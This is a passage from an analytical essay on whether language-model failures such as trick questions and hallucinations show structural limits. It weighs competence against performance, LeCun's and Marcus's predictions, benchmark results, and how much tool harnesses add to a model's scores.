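All four arguments draw support from failures, but a failure does not always show that an ability is missing. Linguists distinguish competence, what somebody knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He proposed putting people and machines under comparable constraints before concluding that one has an ability the other lacks.

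An earlier study had found that LLMs did badly on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people in that study had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen, then at DeepMind, put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf say researchers tend to go wrong here in two ways. They overlook some side condition that stops a model from using an ability it has, or they dismiss a method that works because it isn't the human one.

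Several results already described look like lapses in this sense. Davinci-003 solved most machine problems after seeing two solved examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually chose to drive to the car wash once it was instructed to write down the task first.

The trouble with this defence is that anyone can use it to excuse any failure, by saying that the right prompt would have brought out the ability. The distinction also makes successes weaker evidence of competence, because a model may perform well only by using a memorised answer or a shortcut. Davinci-003, for example, may only have learned to copy one of the numbers in the question.

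A fair rule would apply equally to both cases. If a change gives no information about the answer and the model then succeeds on new questions, including ones without the trap, the model probably already had the ability. If the change directs the model to the trap, whoever wrote the prompt deserves part of the credit. Jo's instructions for the car wash question fall in between, because they didn't mention a trap, but Jo never tried them on a question where walking was right.

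### People make these mistakes too

Many people give the intuitive but wrong answer on CRT problems, and many chose to walk to the car wash. People also confabulate. Patients with some kinds of memory damage, for example, describe events that never happened and believe what they say. If an answer of "10 cents" proved that a model cannot reason, it would prove the same about many of the undergraduates Frederick tested.

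Marcus replies that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think or take drugs, whereas LLM errors come from a different underlying process. He also argues that human error is a poor excuse for machine error, since nobody wants an AI that lies or has psychiatric disorders.

He is right that a model's mistakes are no less harmful because people make similar ones. A nonexistent case in a lawyer's brief does the same damage whether or not people also misremember cases. But the comparison with people shows only that a wrong answer by itself doesn't show that an ability is missing, not that models are reliable. To infer a missing ability from a model's mistakes, a critic also needs evidence that the model produces them by a different process than people do.

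One argument for a structural gap is that people see the trap as soon as someone points it out, while models keep making the mistake. This probably holds for the car wash question, though nobody seems to have measured it. It holds less well for the bat-and-ball problem, where most of the people Meyer and Frederick questioned defended their wrong prices. Models are also inconsistent, often stating the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately but then failing to use it in the task.

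The pattern of successes and failures is a better candidate. OpenAI's comparison table gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Its unverified score on SimpleBench's everyday trick questions is almost the same, and roughly level with that of the nine people who took the test. Unless one of them was a research mathematician, those nine people would have solved none of the FrontierMath problems. Nobody would expect the two kinds of question to be about equally hard for a person who could do that mathematics, though such a person might well miss a trick question.

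Models fail in a way that people don't. Someone who watches a colleague handle difficult work can safely assume that the colleague will manage the easy parts, but that assumption is unsafe with a model. This supports Marcus's claim that models work by a different process, but not that the gap is permanent, since a process can be very unlike ours and still improve until its failures are rare.

### How earlier predictions turned out

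Predictions about what LLMs would never do give some idea of how far to trust the arguments behind them. The record is mixed.

LeCun's clearest prediction was about reasoning. In 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that an LLM's reasoning had to be primitive because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of LLMs, and said that the ability to plan would not come from predicting tokens.

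OpenAI released o1-preview six months later. It spent more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens, which was consistent with LeCun's own statement that total computation was proportional to the length of the answer. OpenAI had changed the training to reward long chains of thought that ended in correct answers. Models have since improved enormously on problems with checkable answers, as Astra's mathematics shows. LeCun could still object that a model writing out its working isn't planning in the abstract way he had in mind, and he may be right. But he had presented primitive reasoning as a visible consequence of the design, and models no longer show it in mathematics.

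In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans made a more careful forecast. They found that larger models were generally less truthful, and suggested that scaling alone was less promising than fine-tuning with a goal other than imitating web text. GPT-4's results supported this, since most of its improvement on the benchmark came from post-training. The limit they found was real, but it applied only to scaling up models trained to imitate web text.

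Marcus wrote in May 2025 that hallucination was "not going away". He said LLMs could not reliably check their output against Wikipedia or an article they were given, and might never be able to on their own. GPT-5 with search was soon answering about 95% of short factual questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of his claim. But his prediction has held up for the harder task of writing long answers with citations, where about 30% of the claims made by the better of two leading systems were still wrong or unsupported, even with search.

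OpenAI's latest figures show a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't settle whether there is a structural gap. The surrounding text describes a threefold improvement in misleading statements that a model makes about its own capabilities, which matches those figures. If the benchmark covers such statements, it has little to do with hallucinations about birthdays or court cases.

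Other claims remain untested. Mirzadeh and colleagues judged the models they studied incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Newer models do far harder mathematics, but no one has cleanly repeated the experiment, which added irrelevant clauses to maths problems. Altered riddles, which pose a similar problem, still misled most leading models in 2026.

Both sides can read too much into this record. Critics choose examples that current models fail, so the next generation is bound to get some of them right. Developers also learn of famous failures, and those failures end up in training data, so a model may answer the published question correctly and still fail similar ones. We would expect this if LeCun's argument about the 80% is right. Fixing an example is evidence against a structural gap only if the model also improves on similar questions that nobody has published.

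### Which system is the argument about?

The critics have mostly kept their positions in 2026. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes LeCun calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In *Please*, DeLong (2026) calls LLMs "compressed correlation engines" and complains about claims that they hallucinate only rarely. His evidence is a chatbot that listed a nonexistent second volume of a fantasy series, with a plot summary, and a week later described a largely imaginary Europe in the Second World War. Such cases show that fabrication persists, but not why. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, by contrast, maintained in 2026 that hallucination is not inherent in LLMs.

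Part of this disagreement is about what "LLM" refers to. In 2020, a language model was a network that continued text. Products in 2026 contain such a network, but developers have trained it to reason at length and connected it to search engines, programs and stored notes.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out what to do, show how much these surroundings matter. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also measured 62.7% for the same model on the same day. The 37-point difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions, so those points belong to the whole system and not to the network alone. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely and doesn't target this test.

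In 2024 LeCun listed four abilities that LLMs lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Stored notes bear on the second of these. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can now keep notes when its input fills up, and search what came before. LeCun could fairly respond that this storage is attached to the LLM rather than part of it, and OpenAI could fairly respond that its customers get the two together.

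Storchan, in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, argues that developers have already changed what they want the network to do. A chain of thought about an arbitrary fact still takes its premises from the model's memory, he explains, so developers rely on search, and memory matters less to them. He gives these scores for successive OpenAI models:

| Model | SimpleQA Verified (facts from memory) | SWE-Bench Pro (programming) |
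|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | not given |

GPT-5.2 recalled fewer facts than GPT-5 but was better at programming. The pattern didn't last, as GPT-5.5 answered far more questions from memory on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5 had. But it shows that a product can improve while the bare network's score falls, so a critic and a developer may report opposite trends about the same model.

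Miranda draws a similar lesson from the argument about compounding errors. If a verifier lets a model recover from its mistakes, the relevant comparison is between the same kind of model with and without a verifier, and the case for abandoning token-by-token generation is much weaker. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can be such a verifier, but no comparable program can check a biography or the advice to walk to a car wash.

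A critic who is describing only the network can be right about its limits and still predict poorly what the next product will do. A claim about the whole system is bolder, and needs evidence of failures that persist whatever is added to the network. Marcus's wish for facts as "first-class citizens" could support either claim. An engineer might meet it by attaching a well-maintained database to an LLM, or might find that the network too often fails to use the database and has to be replaced. Only the second outcome would make the gap structural.

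The car wash question would be a useful test for a structural gap, because it is hard to think of a component that would fix the failure. Answering it requires no fact the model lacks, no calculation and no search. If systems with every tool and plenty of time to reason kept failing new questions of this kind, those failures would be better evidence for a structural gap than more cases of models inventing birthdays, however many there were.
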